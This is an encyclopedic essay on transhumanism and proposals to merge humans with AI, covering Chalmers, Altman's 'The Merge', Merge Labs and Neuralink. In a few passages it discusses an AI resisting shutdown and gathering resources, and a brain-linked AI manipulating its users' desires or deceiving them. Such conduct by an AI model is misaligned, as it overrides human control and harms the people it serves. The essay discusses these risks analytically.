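# Merging with AI: transhumanism and the risk that humans become marginal

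## What is claimed and what is feared

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of human bodies and minds. An AI that thinks better than its makers might help them past those limits, or it might leave them behind. Some transhumanists, and some of the people who build AI systems, therefore favour integration, or merger, meaning any arrangement in which a person and an AI system work as one agent. Their critics answer that people cannot change as fast as the technology does, so a person joined to a machine would soon add little to what the pair did, and people in general would become marginal, with little effect on what happens.

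### From Huxley to the organised movement

The word "transhumanism" became known through a short essay, *Transhumanism* (1957), by Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first director of UNESCO. Huxley had used the word in a lecture in 1951, and *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) reports a suggestion that he had met it in the work of W. D. Lighthall, a Canadian essayist writing in 1940. He used it to mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and he expected the change to come from education, a better social environment and the cultivation of the inner life. The anthropologist Abou Farman, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Transhumanism* (2022), finds it noteworthy that Huxley left out machines, since he and his fellow eugenicists speculated freely elsewhere about space travel and reproductive technology.

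The organised movement took shape in California in the 1980s. The philosopher Max More and a collaborator started the Extropy Institute, and in 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More repeats his 1990 definition of transhumanism as philosophies that would use science and technology to take the evolution of intelligence past "its currently human form and human limitations". This definition drops Huxley's condition that man should remain man. As Negro (2025) points out in *The Surprising Convergence of Transhumanism and Posthumanism*, Huxley had no notion of a posthuman, a being whose abilities vastly exceed ours, and the modern movement treats that being as its goal. A merger that left nothing recognisably human could therefore count as a success under More's definition,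 even though it would violate Huxley's condition.

Both transhumanists and their critics raise the prospect of humans becoming marginal. Farman describes transhumanists arguing that machine intelligence will one day make humans obsolete, but also that humans have always developed together with their tools, so a human–machine hybrid is nothing very new.

Critical posthumanism is a separate school with a confusingly similar name. Negro traces it to continental philosophy and literary criticism, and defines it by its rejection of the idea that humans are unique and superior. Its members use "posthuman" to mean a new way for people to see themselves, which requires no enhancement of body or mind.

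### Ways of joining a person to a machine

Integration covers arrangements that have little in common beyond the idea that a person and an AI form a joint agent. In the loosest, a person constantly consults an external assistant and acts on its answers. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge already counted this as a gain in intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test.

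A brain–computer interface connects a person to a computer more intimately, by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Engineers measure its speed in bits per second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but only with a huge number of electrodes in exactly the right places. He thought it would be far harder still to add a new fast channel rather than use one of the brain's existing pathways. He suggested that researchers might have to implant the electrodes while the brain was forming, and try this first on animal embryos.

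The most complete form of merging is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means copying a brain's structure into software that reproduces its working closely enough to behave as the original would. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has done much to popularise the idea. The word "joined" fits this form less well, because no biological person remains alongside the machine.

Ways of merging with AI differ in what a person loses when the machine is switched off. Someone who uses an AI assistant works more slowly but is otherwise the same person, except perhaps for some skills lost through long use. Someone with an implant loses a channel they may have come to use without thinking, and an uploaded mind stops running altogether.

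Drugs, gene editing and embryo selection belong with these, although they don't connect a person to a machine. They are means of enhancement, which raises a healthy person's abilities above their previous level, whereas treatment restores lost abilities. The implant that treats Vinge's stroke patient would enhance a healthy person. Negro notes that education and memory techniques also count as enhancement, but transhumanists focus mostly on technology because they expect it to have larger effects. Biological enhancement is in a sense an alternative to merging with machines, since it would let people keep up with them while remaining separate.

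### The argument for integration

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the favourable claim its clearest form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He reached it by elimination, roughly as follows.

1. Suppose people create AI systems that far exceed them at nearly all mental work.
2. Humans then face extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration.
3. Extinction, isolation and inferiority are each worse for humans than integration.
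4. So humans should prefer integration.

Isolation means that humans and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Inferiority means that they share a world and humans are the lesser party. Integration means that humans become superintelligent themselves.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third premise. Chalmers takes the badness of extinction as obvious, at least from a self-interested standpoint. He compares isolation to a society that shuts itself off from progress elsewhere, and expects many people to dislike it. That is a fairly mild objection, since plenty of communities keep their distance from new technology and seem content. He objects to inferiority because it may be unworkable, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and because it threatens to "greatly diminish the significance of our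 lives". He grants that inferiority would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but still thinks it much better to be their peers. A reader who cares more about comfort and safety than about status could accept benevolent inferiority and reject the conclusion.

The argument also sets a high bar for what counts as integration. Somebody with an excellent assistant has not become superintelligent and remains, in Chalmers's terms, an inferior with good tools. He accepts that to match the speed and capacity of machines, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". Read strictly, then, the elimination argument supports uploading or gradually replacing the brain. It supports implants or assistants only if a partial merger secures part of the benefit or leads to a complete one.

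Chalmers allows that enhanced humans might be the first superhuman intelligences, or that machines might come first and then enhance humans because their designers made them value doing so. In the second case, someone must already have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Merging would then depend on superintelligence already being safe, so it could not be the way to make it safe.

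Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He put his hopes in reaching it through what he called intelligence amplification, in which people grow more capable through networks, interfaces and teamwork with computers. He thought this would be much easier than building a separate machine mind, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved" and engineers could build on a working mind without first having to explain it. Most of the projects he listed were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, artists to work with graphics programs as partners, and researchers to study how a networked group could outperform its members. He did not want less money for AI research, and expected AI and amplification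 research to help each other. Amplification was therefore a second route to the Singularity that would not stop people from building machine minds.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer route, but he became doubtful. An early reader told him that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself worried that millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might turn out more benign than an amplified human one. This is a problem for anyone who favours merging because they expect the human half to be the trustworthy one. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, gave a different reason for merging in a 2017 essay, presenting it as a way to avoid conflict between humans and AI.

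### The argument that people become marginal

The worry can take the same form.

1. AI systems improve at a pace that engineering and competition set.
2. Human bodies, habits and institutions adjust more slowly.
3. When a person and a machine work together, the machine's share of the result grows as the machine improves, while the person's part stays about the same.
4. People keep influence, income and standing largely because others need what they contribute.
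5. So people become marginal, and those who merge only become so later.

This argument does not require a hostile machine or a seizure of power, but it does require premise 4, which is open to question. Children and pensioners have rights and incomes that do not depend on their output, and perhaps everyone could live that way. It is a hard economic and political question whether such protections would last once hardly anyone's work was needed.

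Premise 3 fails if people can upgrade the human part as easily as the machine part, which Chalmers hopes uploading would allow. He and the critics both start from the slowness of brains. Chalmers concludes that people should eventually leave their brains behind, while the critics conclude that any merger that keeps the brain is temporary. Both could be right, and the dispute would then be about whether the upload is still the person and how long such a merger would last.

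"Marginal" has several meanings, and an argument that establishes one may not establish the others. People are causally marginal when events would go much the same way without their choices. The people affected can find this hard to see. Even in Vinge's best case, in which humans become their own successors, he imagined that those who stayed unaltered might receive kind treatment and "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People are economically marginal when nobody has reason to pay for their labour. Vinge saw this beginning in 1993, with truly productive work falling to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". People are politically marginal when those who govern can do without their consent and cooperation. Vinge repeated a remark by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer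 needed citizens.

Loss of purpose differs from other losses because it concerns how a life seems to the person living it or how much that life matters. Chalmers had this in mind when he wrote of diminished significance. An amateur violinist may have plenty of purpose without affecting the course of music, while a shareholder living on dividends from automated firms may have wealth and a vote but not know what to do all day. Successionists think it acceptable or even good for digital minds to replace humanity, so they might not consider it a tragedy if humans became marginal in every sense.

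### How fast people adapt

Premise 2 of the worry is a claim about how fast people can adjust to a changed environment, which is called their adaptive capacity. People adjust through biology, individual learning and institutions, at very different speeds.

Human biology is the slowest to change. In *Social Change* (1922) the American sociologist William Ogburn observed that cultural conditions were changing more often than at any time in history, while human biology changed no faster than before, because it depends on mutations, which are very rare. Individuals adapt faster, because they can learn and retrain within a few years, but they have limits too. In 1970 the writer Alvin Toffler gave the name "future shock" to the stress and disorientation that come from too much change in too short a time. Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, quote him on the need for balance between the pace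 of environmental change and "the limited pace of human response".

The standard idea for institutions is Ogburn's cultural lag, the period of maladjustment that follows when one part of a culture changes faster than another part that depends on it. Technology usually changes first, and laws, customs and organisations follow. Ogburn's classic example was the motor car, which went faster than existing roads and road-building customs could accommodate. Briggle and Mitcham add nuclear weapons, for which no sufficiently competent political institution has appeared. The delay can be long even when the remedy is known. Germany had compensation for industrial accidents in 1884, but American states took decades to follow, partly because only workers suffered the injuries, while the legislators who had to act represented everybody.

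A lag is hard to measure because nobody can say exactly when an institution fits its circumstances. Briggle and Mitcham also object to the idea that culture follows technology and has a duty to catch up. Culture sometimes leads, and people can choose to slow or redirect an invention instead of adjusting to it. If that holds for AI, the first premise of the worry describes a policy that could change. Vinge would have disagreed, because he thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so compelling that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

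Merging with AI, where it works, speeds up biological and individual adaptation, but it does much less to help institutions adapt. An implant might let someone keep pace at work, but it does not change labour laws or a constitution, and political marginality depends heavily on laws like these.

Both arguments leave out details that determine which of them fits a particular merger. One is whether the merger joins a person to a program or a population to a network. Vinge thought the internet and its users might reach the Singularity before anything else did, but he left it unclear what a single user would amount to in that system. Another is what the human part still contributes. Vinge complained that decision-support programs were too much like oracles. He wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user, since a person who only receives answers adds nothing to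 them. A third is who decides. Vinge recommended software that would bind a team into something like a single organism, but not for political meetings, where he expected it to enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

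## Altman's argument that merging avoids conflict with AI

Chalmers preferred integration because he thought human lives would have less meaning if humans were inferior to AI. Sam Altman's reason for merging is closer to self-defence. He published it in 2017, two years after he helped found OpenAI, which was trying to bring about the future he described.

Altman makes the case in a few hundred words in *The Merge* and leaves some of the reasoning unstated. The steps are roughly as follows.

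1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI that is smarter than they are, and probably nobody can stop this.
2. Humanity and superhuman AI will then resemble two species that both want to be dominant, on Earth and beyond.
3. Only one of them can be dominant, so they will come into conflict.
4. If people and AI merge, they can form one team, whose members all care about each other's well-being.
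5. A merger is therefore probably the best outcome that people can hope for.

Altman foresaw that without a merger, humanity would serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do.

Altman thought a merger could take different forms. People could put electrodes in their brains, or they could "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) recalls that Altman described a more extreme version to *The New Yorker* in 2016, in which people upload their brains to the cloud, and said he would love that. In 2017, Altman thought the merge had already been under way for a few years, because phones told people what to do and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search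 engines determined what they thought.

These examples fit badly with the conclusion. Altman wrote that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet" and that he was angry and unhappy more often than before. A feed that holds someone's attention for advertising revenue is entangled with that person's life, but it doesn't care about their well-being, so it isn't a teammate in the sense his argument requires. He uses "merge" both for growing dependence on machines, which may well be hard to stop, and for a partnership of mutual concern, which would be good if anyone could achieve it. Evidence that the dependence has begun is a poor guide to whether the partnership will follow.

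### Whether people and AI would fight

Altman thinks nobody can stop superhuman AI because, he argues, scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. That may be true, but they can take a long time. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. A defender of Altman can answer with Vinge's point about money and military power, since AI, unlike human cloning, promises a great deal of both.

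Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, discusses how limits on AI could be enforced in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Because software can be copied for free, he argues, governments that wanted a hard limit on AI would have to police its distribution everywhere, put the world's AI data centres under a global institution, or destroy them. He thinks this would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion. That is a reason to expect limits to be expensive and unpleasant, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

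Altman's position has since shifted. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called in November 2026 for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. This does not strictly contradict his earlier argument, because limiting a technology is different from stopping it. But if companies can agree on limits and keep to them, people could avoid both merging and fading away by keeping AI separate from themselves and no more capable than they can manage.

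The claim that an AI would want to be dominant depends on comparing AI to a species. Animals compete for food and territory because their ancestors survived by doing so, and no AI system has that ancestry. Altman wrote that algorithms optimise for what their creators tell them to, though in ways nobody could work out. By that description, an AI would seek dominance only if somebody gave it that aim, either deliberately or by accident during training.

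Altman's argument does not need the comparison. Nick Bostrom, among others, has argued that almost any ambitious goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. A system whose goal is to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone unplugged it. Such a system could come into conflict with people without caring about dominance.

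This keeps the prediction of conflict defensible, but makes the conflict less absolute. Although two parties cannot both be dominant, they can divide land and energy, and people often settle disputes this way when fighting would leave them worse off than sharing. The danger comes when one side is so strong that it doesn't need to bargain. To avoid this, a merger would have to make people strong enough to be worth bargaining with, which is much harder than making them friendly with a machine.

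Whether merging avoids conflict also depends on how many people and AI systems merge. If a billion people merged with AI systems from a handful of companies, several billion people would remain unmerged. Other AI systems would still run factories, trade shares and write software with no person attached, and their owners would have little reason to attach one if it slowed the work down. Conflict could also arise among the merged. Belonging to one species has not kept humans from fighting wars, and people who merged would still live in rival countries and work for rival firms.

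Merging might still help even if only some people merged, provided they could restrain everyone else. This would require a person joined to an AI to be more capable than a similar AI working alone, which Altman gives no reason to expect.

Ball's case for fusion avoids several of these problems because it does not depend on AI seeking to harm humanity, which he says is not the real difficulty. He imagines that everyone will soon have the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a hundred-person one, then a thousand-person one. Each person would be like a chief executive whose staff never sleep and are expert in every field, but the AI systems might deal with one another in ways that people don't understand in detail. He concludes that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up".

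He compares a closer link to AI with writing. He argues that before people could put thoughts on a page and look at them, they could hardly have followed more than the simplest chains of reasoning, so writing changed what a human mind could do. He hopes that the link might do something similar, for instance by making people aware of connections between their own ideas that they had not noticed. He also thinks the AI would gain, because people use much of what they know without being able to put it into words, and a link to the brain might let the machine draw on this tacit knowledge.

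The comparison with writing, though appealing, supports a weaker conclusion than Ball wants. Writing made people more capable than before, but they never had to keep pace with a competitor that was also improving. Ball admits that "we have no idea" whether any of these technologies would let people keep up with AI. He thinks people should try because they may otherwise lose their primacy.

Altman's idea of merging at least offers a possible plan, though so far a very sketchy one, to people who want humans to stay in charge but are unsure how. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi listed Ball in *AI #195* among those who oppose handing the future over to AIs. In *AI #197*, Zvi shares that opposition but complains that rejecting a handover is not a plan, because once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse in some way.

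### Whether the AI must already be safe

Like Chalmers's machines-first scenario, Altman's argument seems to work only if somebody has already solved alignment. An AI that would fight people for control has aims that clash with theirs. Connecting it to their brains would not remove the clash, and might give it a new way to win. If the AI already cared about people's well-being, there would be no conflict for the merger to prevent. People might still want to merge for other reasons, but they would not need to do it for safety.

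The risk is easiest to see with devices that write to the brain as well as read from it. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes an experiment on people with severe opioid addiction, in which a single twenty-minute session of ultrasound aimed at the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward, reduced their craving for drugs for up to 90 days. This could be a great relief for those patients, but whoever controlled a more precise device might be able to weaken or strengthen other desires too. A person whose wishes had drifted towards the machine's would feel that they were both on one team and would not notice any conflict. Nobody has shown such fine control over what people want, but Altman's trouble with the internet suggests that a screen can already influence desires more crudely.

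Intuitively, an AI that is part of us would share our aims. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that its motives might then be tied to ours more firmly than if engineers had programmed them in. Strad acknowledges that this is speculation and also asks whether connecting to a superintelligence would give anyone control of it. It is hard to see why it would, since a connection carries signals, and what the AI does with them depends on its goals.

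Ball's point about tacit knowledge strengthens this answer. Alignment is difficult partly because people cannot fully say what they want. Ball thinks an AI with enough access to brain data might state a user's desires better than the user could, and so misunderstand the user less often. This is a real benefit, but only if the AI is already trying to serve the user. An AI with other aims could use the same understanding to deceive them.

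A more cautious device would read from the brain without writing to it. In October 2025, before Altman's brain-interface company had announced itself, Buntz (2025), in *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, described reports that pointed to a "read-only" device. Altman had said at a press dinner that August that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond. A read-only link removes the most direct route by which an AI could alter its user's mind, although the replies would still reach the user through eyes and ears. It also removes most of what made the arrangement sound like a merger. The person can instruct a separate system more quickly, but the link gives that system no added reason to act in the person's interests.

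Perhaps the best reply is that people could merge in stages. They could connect themselves to systems too weak to do much damage, learn what goes wrong and fix it before moving to stronger ones. Engineers usually make dangerous things safe this way, and it would fit the stepwise safeguards that Altman now favours. But safety would then come from testing each system before people join it, rather than from the merger itself. People would also have to notice when a stage has gone badly, and Altman remarked in 2017 that "gradual processes are hard to notice".

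### Merge Labs and what it has shown

In January 2026 Altman's interest in merging took the form of a company, Merge Labs, which researches and develops brain–computer interfaces. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) names Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity", alongside the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge's first funding round but did not say how much. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) and Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, which draws on an interview with all the founders except Altman, both put the round at $252 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a source who told TechCrunch it was $250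 million.

Most existing implants use electrodes in or near the brain to record the electrical activity of neurons. The signal is clearest when the electrodes lie beside the neurons, but inserting them can damage tissue, and scarring weakens the signal over time. Each implant usually covers only one region. Merge hopes to use ultrasound to reach much more of the brain with less surgery.

Ultrasound measures blood flow rather than the electrical activity itself. The device sends high-frequency sound into the brain and picks up echoes from moving red blood cells. Active neurons draw more blood, so a computer can use the echoes to work out roughly which regions are busy. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, gives the resolution as about a tenth of a millimetre, which is very fine for a method that need not pierce the brain.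 A new image can arrive every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but blood flow takes one to two seconds to respond to the neurons, so faster imaging does not help. In a conversation held this way, the computer would lag behind the person's thoughts.

Merge's answer is to add proteins to the neurons, which Norman calls molecular reporters. The proteins would change how a neuron responds to ultrasound when it becomes active, so the device could track neurons more closely than blood flow allows. The company has not explained how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, but points out that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain and that making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first devices might also still require surgery, because they might have to sit on the dura, the membrane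 that covers the brain.

The results in people so far come from Forest Neurotech, the non-profit where Norman and Aflalo used to work. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that Forest's team, working with medical centres in Los Angeles, used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in patients with brain injuries. As of October 2026, Merge had not announced what medical or commercial uses it planned to offer. Systems that both read and alter brain activity by ultrasound are still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to Zhang, and nobody yet knows whether years of exposure would be safe.

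Blania told Core Memory that the work will probably take many years. According to Avvenire, solid results are more than a decade away, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, citing a report in *Nature*, says the technology will take decades. If superhuman AI arrives first, this route will come too late to do what Altman said in 2017 he wanted from a merger.

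Even a working device would mainly be a better way to operate a computer. OpenAI describes brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, and expects AI to help by interpreting people's intentions from "limited and noisy signals". That help could be very useful, but the noisier the signal, the more the software has to infer, and the more of the message comes from the machine. Journalists also use "merge" loosely. *The Merge* (Vance, 2026), a magazine story with the same title as Altman's essay, applies the word to the first person with an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, who uses the implant to move a cursor with his mind.

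Altman's public language has also become milder. Torres quotes a message of 1 May 2026 in which he said that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", rather than entities to replace them. Torres takes this as an attempt to calm fears about layoffs and contrasts it with the essay of 2017. The two are not flatly inconsistent, since a merger would also augment people. But Altman's main reason for merging was to avoid conflict with an AI that wants to be the dominant species, and a tool would have no such aim. That reason disappears if OpenAI can make sure that it only ever builds tools. Otherwise, the message expresses a hope about AI, and the 2017 argument still needs an answer.

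### Whether people could refuse

D. Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur, argued in a 2026 TED talk that competition will make it hard to refuse this technology. Ball had reached a similar view two years earlier. He hopes that people will be able to opt out of merging for medical, family, religious or other personal reasons, but expects that those who merge will outcompete those who do not, "perhaps comically so". He says this is his greatest worry about the merge. According to Bloomberg, entrepreneurs and investors across Silicon Valley anticipate that people will be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains.

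If one of two accountants competing for the same clients gets a brain interface, she can handle twice as many accounts and lower her prices. The other loses business until he gets one too. Then neither has an advantage, and although their clients pay less, both accountants have taken on the medical risk, the running costs and the exposure of their brain data. Ball quotes Tocqueville's remark that when every profession is open to everybody, each person's hopes grow while their individual power shrinks. He finds this reassuring because the new abilities will seem less extraordinary once everyone has them. It also means that the advantage each person sought by merging may vanish once the others merge too.

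The second accountant chose freely in the sense that nobody forced him. But a new option normally leaves people at least as well off, because they can ignore it, and he could not ignore this one without losing the living he already had. He may have understood the risks and signed the consent form willingly, and still have wished that nobody had invented the device.

People have always faced such pressure, and literacy is a fair argument against treating all of it as an injustice. Someone who cannot read has far fewer jobs to choose from, but we don't usually think of literate people as victims of coercion, and most of them are glad they learned. Reading, however, needs no surgery, and no company can withdraw it. Competitive pressure is easier to accept when adopting the technology requires little sacrifice and people can change their minds later, which is much more true of a phone than of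 a brain implant.

Widespread adoption of implants would be poor evidence that people wanted to merge with AI if many of them had done it to keep their jobs. Enthusiasts would probably cite it as proof if, for example, half of all workers had an implant in 2050.

Ball is very sceptical of regulation in this area, yet concludes that governments will eventually have to protect those who opt out. The form of that protection is unclear. A law could forbid employers from requiring an interface, but it could not make workers without one equally productive, and it might not apply to firms abroad. Governments could instead pay an income to those who fell behind. That would keep them comfortable, but they would still be economically marginal, which is what merging was supposed to prevent.

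### Who owns the other half

The argument so far leaves out the company that would supply the AI, and probably the device, for a merger. Torres asks who would own the computers that run digital minds, and who would get the chance to merge at all. Torres is certain that the rich would keep merging to themselves, and cites their gated communities, bunkers and plans to leave for Mars.

The question about ownership is a good one, but the prediction about access is less convincing. Technology companies have generally made more money by selling to everybody than by keeping others out, and Shapiro says Merge wants its device to be "usable by as many people as possible". Cost could still exclude most people for a long time, particularly if each user needed gene therapy at the prices Core Memory mentions. Even if nearly everyone got access, the terms might be very unequal, with the fastest service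 going to those who paid most. Under the competitive pressure Ball describes, even a modest delay between rich and poor users could decide who got the work.

Control of the data matters as much as the price. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose main objection to merging concerns personal identity, has also warned that companies might sell people's innermost thoughts. Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge, and OpenAI has invested in Merge and will work with it on AI models, so the same firm could have a stake in both the brain interface and the AI it connects to. Infobae's *OpenAI quiere probar implantes cerebrales que puedan detectar y tratar el cáncer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's startup fund has also backed Coherence Neuro, which is developing an implant to detect and treat brain tumours. Coherence's chief executive said that nothing in its agreements with OpenAI gives OpenAI access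 to brain or health data. OpenAI's announcement about Merge contains no such assurance.

A company can also fail, as some people with implants have already experienced. Second Sight, a Californian firm, made a retinal implant called the Argus II for people who had lost their sight to an inherited disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small processor worn by the user, which sent signals to 60 electrodes on the retina to produce patches of light. Some users could make out doorways or the edge of a pavement, though the implant did not restore normal sight.

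In *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Second Sight stopped making its retinal implants in 2019, then nearly went out of business and laid off most of its staff in 2020. More than 350 people around the world had the company's implants in their eyes and could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. One Dutch user broke his processor and got his artificial vision back only because he found a spare through other people. An implant that no longer works can also interfere with medical scans, and removing it may be painful or expensive.

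The Argus II had nothing like a modern AI in it and did not enhance anyone beyond normal human abilities. Its users at least returned to a condition they had lived with before. Someone who had worked for twenty years with an AI connected to their brain might have no earlier life to go back to, especially if their colleagues still had their AIs. Requiring makers to set money aside for long-term support, or to release their designs if they closed, would reduce this risk, but it would not help if a company stayed in business and raised its prices.

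The new laws on neural data mostly restrict what companies may do with recordings of the brain. In 2024 Colorado and California added data from the nervous system to the sensitive information protected by their consumer privacy laws. Chile went further by amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-reading headsets, to delete the data it held on a former senator. These laws don't require a company to keep an implant working, and they leave it free to choose the connected AI's goals.

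The American laws also define neural data narrowly. Colorado's covers it only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. California's excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so a mood that a chatbot infers from typed messages falls outside the new category, though ordinary privacy rules may still apply. The neural-data provisions therefore don't cover the merger that Altman said had already begun through phones and feeds.

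UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. This comes closer to addressing the pressure Ball worries about than the privacy laws do. But the recommendation does not bind governments, and an employee whose firm preferred to promote people with implants could not sue under it.

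## Neuralink and the claim that a faster connection keeps people relevant

Altman wanted people to merge with AI to avoid conflict between the two. Elon Musk worries that even without conflict, people could be of little use to a fast machine because they exchange information so slowly. In 2016 he co-founded Neuralink, which makes an experimental brain implant for people with paralysis. He hopes that later versions will help healthy people keep up with AI.

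### Musk's argument

Musk explains his reasoning in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, an interview from August 2024. People send only a few bits per second when they talk or type, and Musk puts their average over a whole day below one. An AI might communicate at trillions of bits per second. He says even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence, because it would be "like talking to a tree". He proposes a connection that carries more information per second, so that humans and AI can live in closer symbiosis.

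Musk also thinks language wastes effort. A speaker has to squeeze a concept into a few syllables and hope the listener unpacks them into roughly the same concept, and he believes much of the brain's work goes into this squeezing. He concedes that it may be good for people, since it forces them to decide what matters. He expects people with a faster link to become more long-winded, much as software became bloated once computers had more memory. If he is right, sending a thousand times as many bits would increase what people get across by much less than a thousandfold.

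The argument works only if the speed of the connection is what holds people back and people have something worth sending. On the second point, Musk suggests that humans could be a "source of will". He describes the limbic system, brain structures involved in emotion and basic drives, as wanting things, and the cortex as working out how to get them, with phones and computers as a third layer that helps. The cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system but mostly serves it, so perhaps a far cleverer AI would serve the whole person in the same way.

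This would give people a role, but it isn't clear why that role needs much bandwidth. On Musk's account, the limbic system keeps its place because the cortex works to please it, however fast or slow its messages are. An AI that cared about people could wait for them, as parents wait for small children to finish a sentence. A faster link is no more likely than Altman's merger to make an indifferent AI care about people.

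### From electrodes to a command

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Neurons there can still fire when a paralysed person tries to move a hand, although the signal never reaches the muscles. The electrodes pick up the neurons' brief electrical pulses, called spikes.

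A program called a decoder then turns the spikes into commands. During calibration the participant attempts known movements, and the decoder learns which firing patterns go with each movement. Afterwards it can estimate from a new pattern what the person is trying to do and move the cursor to match. Tesla Mag, which summarises Neuralink's announcements, reports that participants start by trying to move their hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about it and the cursor goes where they want.

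Users can trigger a command by imagining a movement that doesn't resemble it. In Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6*, a participant presses the square button on a PlayStation controller by imagining a tap of his ring finger, and raises the nose of an aeroplane by imagining sliding his right hand forward. Speech implants similarly use the attempt to move the mouth. Yehya describes one at the University of California, Davis, that has no connection with Neuralink. Its 256 electrodes record from a region that coordinates speech, and its software translates the activity into phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and then into words.

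These devices therefore pick up a message only after the brain has turned it into an attempted or imagined movement. They bypass the muscles, which is what a paralysed person needs, but the user still has to squeeze concepts into symbols, which is what Musk complained about.

The signals also drift from day to day, as the electrodes shift slightly and the person's condition varies, so a decoder gradually loses accuracy. Participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating it. Neuralink tried to reduce that time by training software on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings, without labels for what each person had meant to do. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that some participants now need only about 10 minutes a week, and that in one experiment a participant could use a decoder calibrated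 about 20 months earlier. Neuralink has also tried a cursor that jumps straight to the target the software predicts the person wants.

### What a bit rate measures

Neuralink measures cursor control with a game called Webgrid, in which the player has to click one marked square after another on a grid. The version in Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* has 35 rows and 35 columns. Neuralink calculates the score from the size of the grid, the number of correct selections minus wrong ones, and the number of click types. The company does not print its formula there, but researchers on brain–computer interfaces commonly use one that fits this description:

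bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ time in seconds

N is the number of options, and the logarithm gives the number of bits needed to pick out one of them. Researchers subtract one from N because one key on an on-screen keyboard has to be used for deleting mistakes. They subtract wrong selections from correct ones because the user has to make another selection to undo each mistake.

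Suppose a player makes 60 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in 60 seconds on a 35 by 35 grid. The grid has 1,225 squares, and log₂(1,224) is about 10.26. The net score is 60 − 2 = 58 selections, so the rate is 10.26 × 58 ÷ 60, or about 9.9 bits per second.

The settings can change the score considerably. If the formula treats a left click and a right click on the same square as different options, a player who uses three click types has 3,675 options, and the same 58 selections score about 11.4. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless the players used the same settings.

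The player doesn't choose the targets, so the score measures how quickly and precisely they can carry out an instruction. That makes it a fair test of a cursor, but it doesn't measure how fast they think or how much they have to say. Ordinary work on a computer also seldom consists of picking one of 1,225 equally likely squares.

### What participants have achieved

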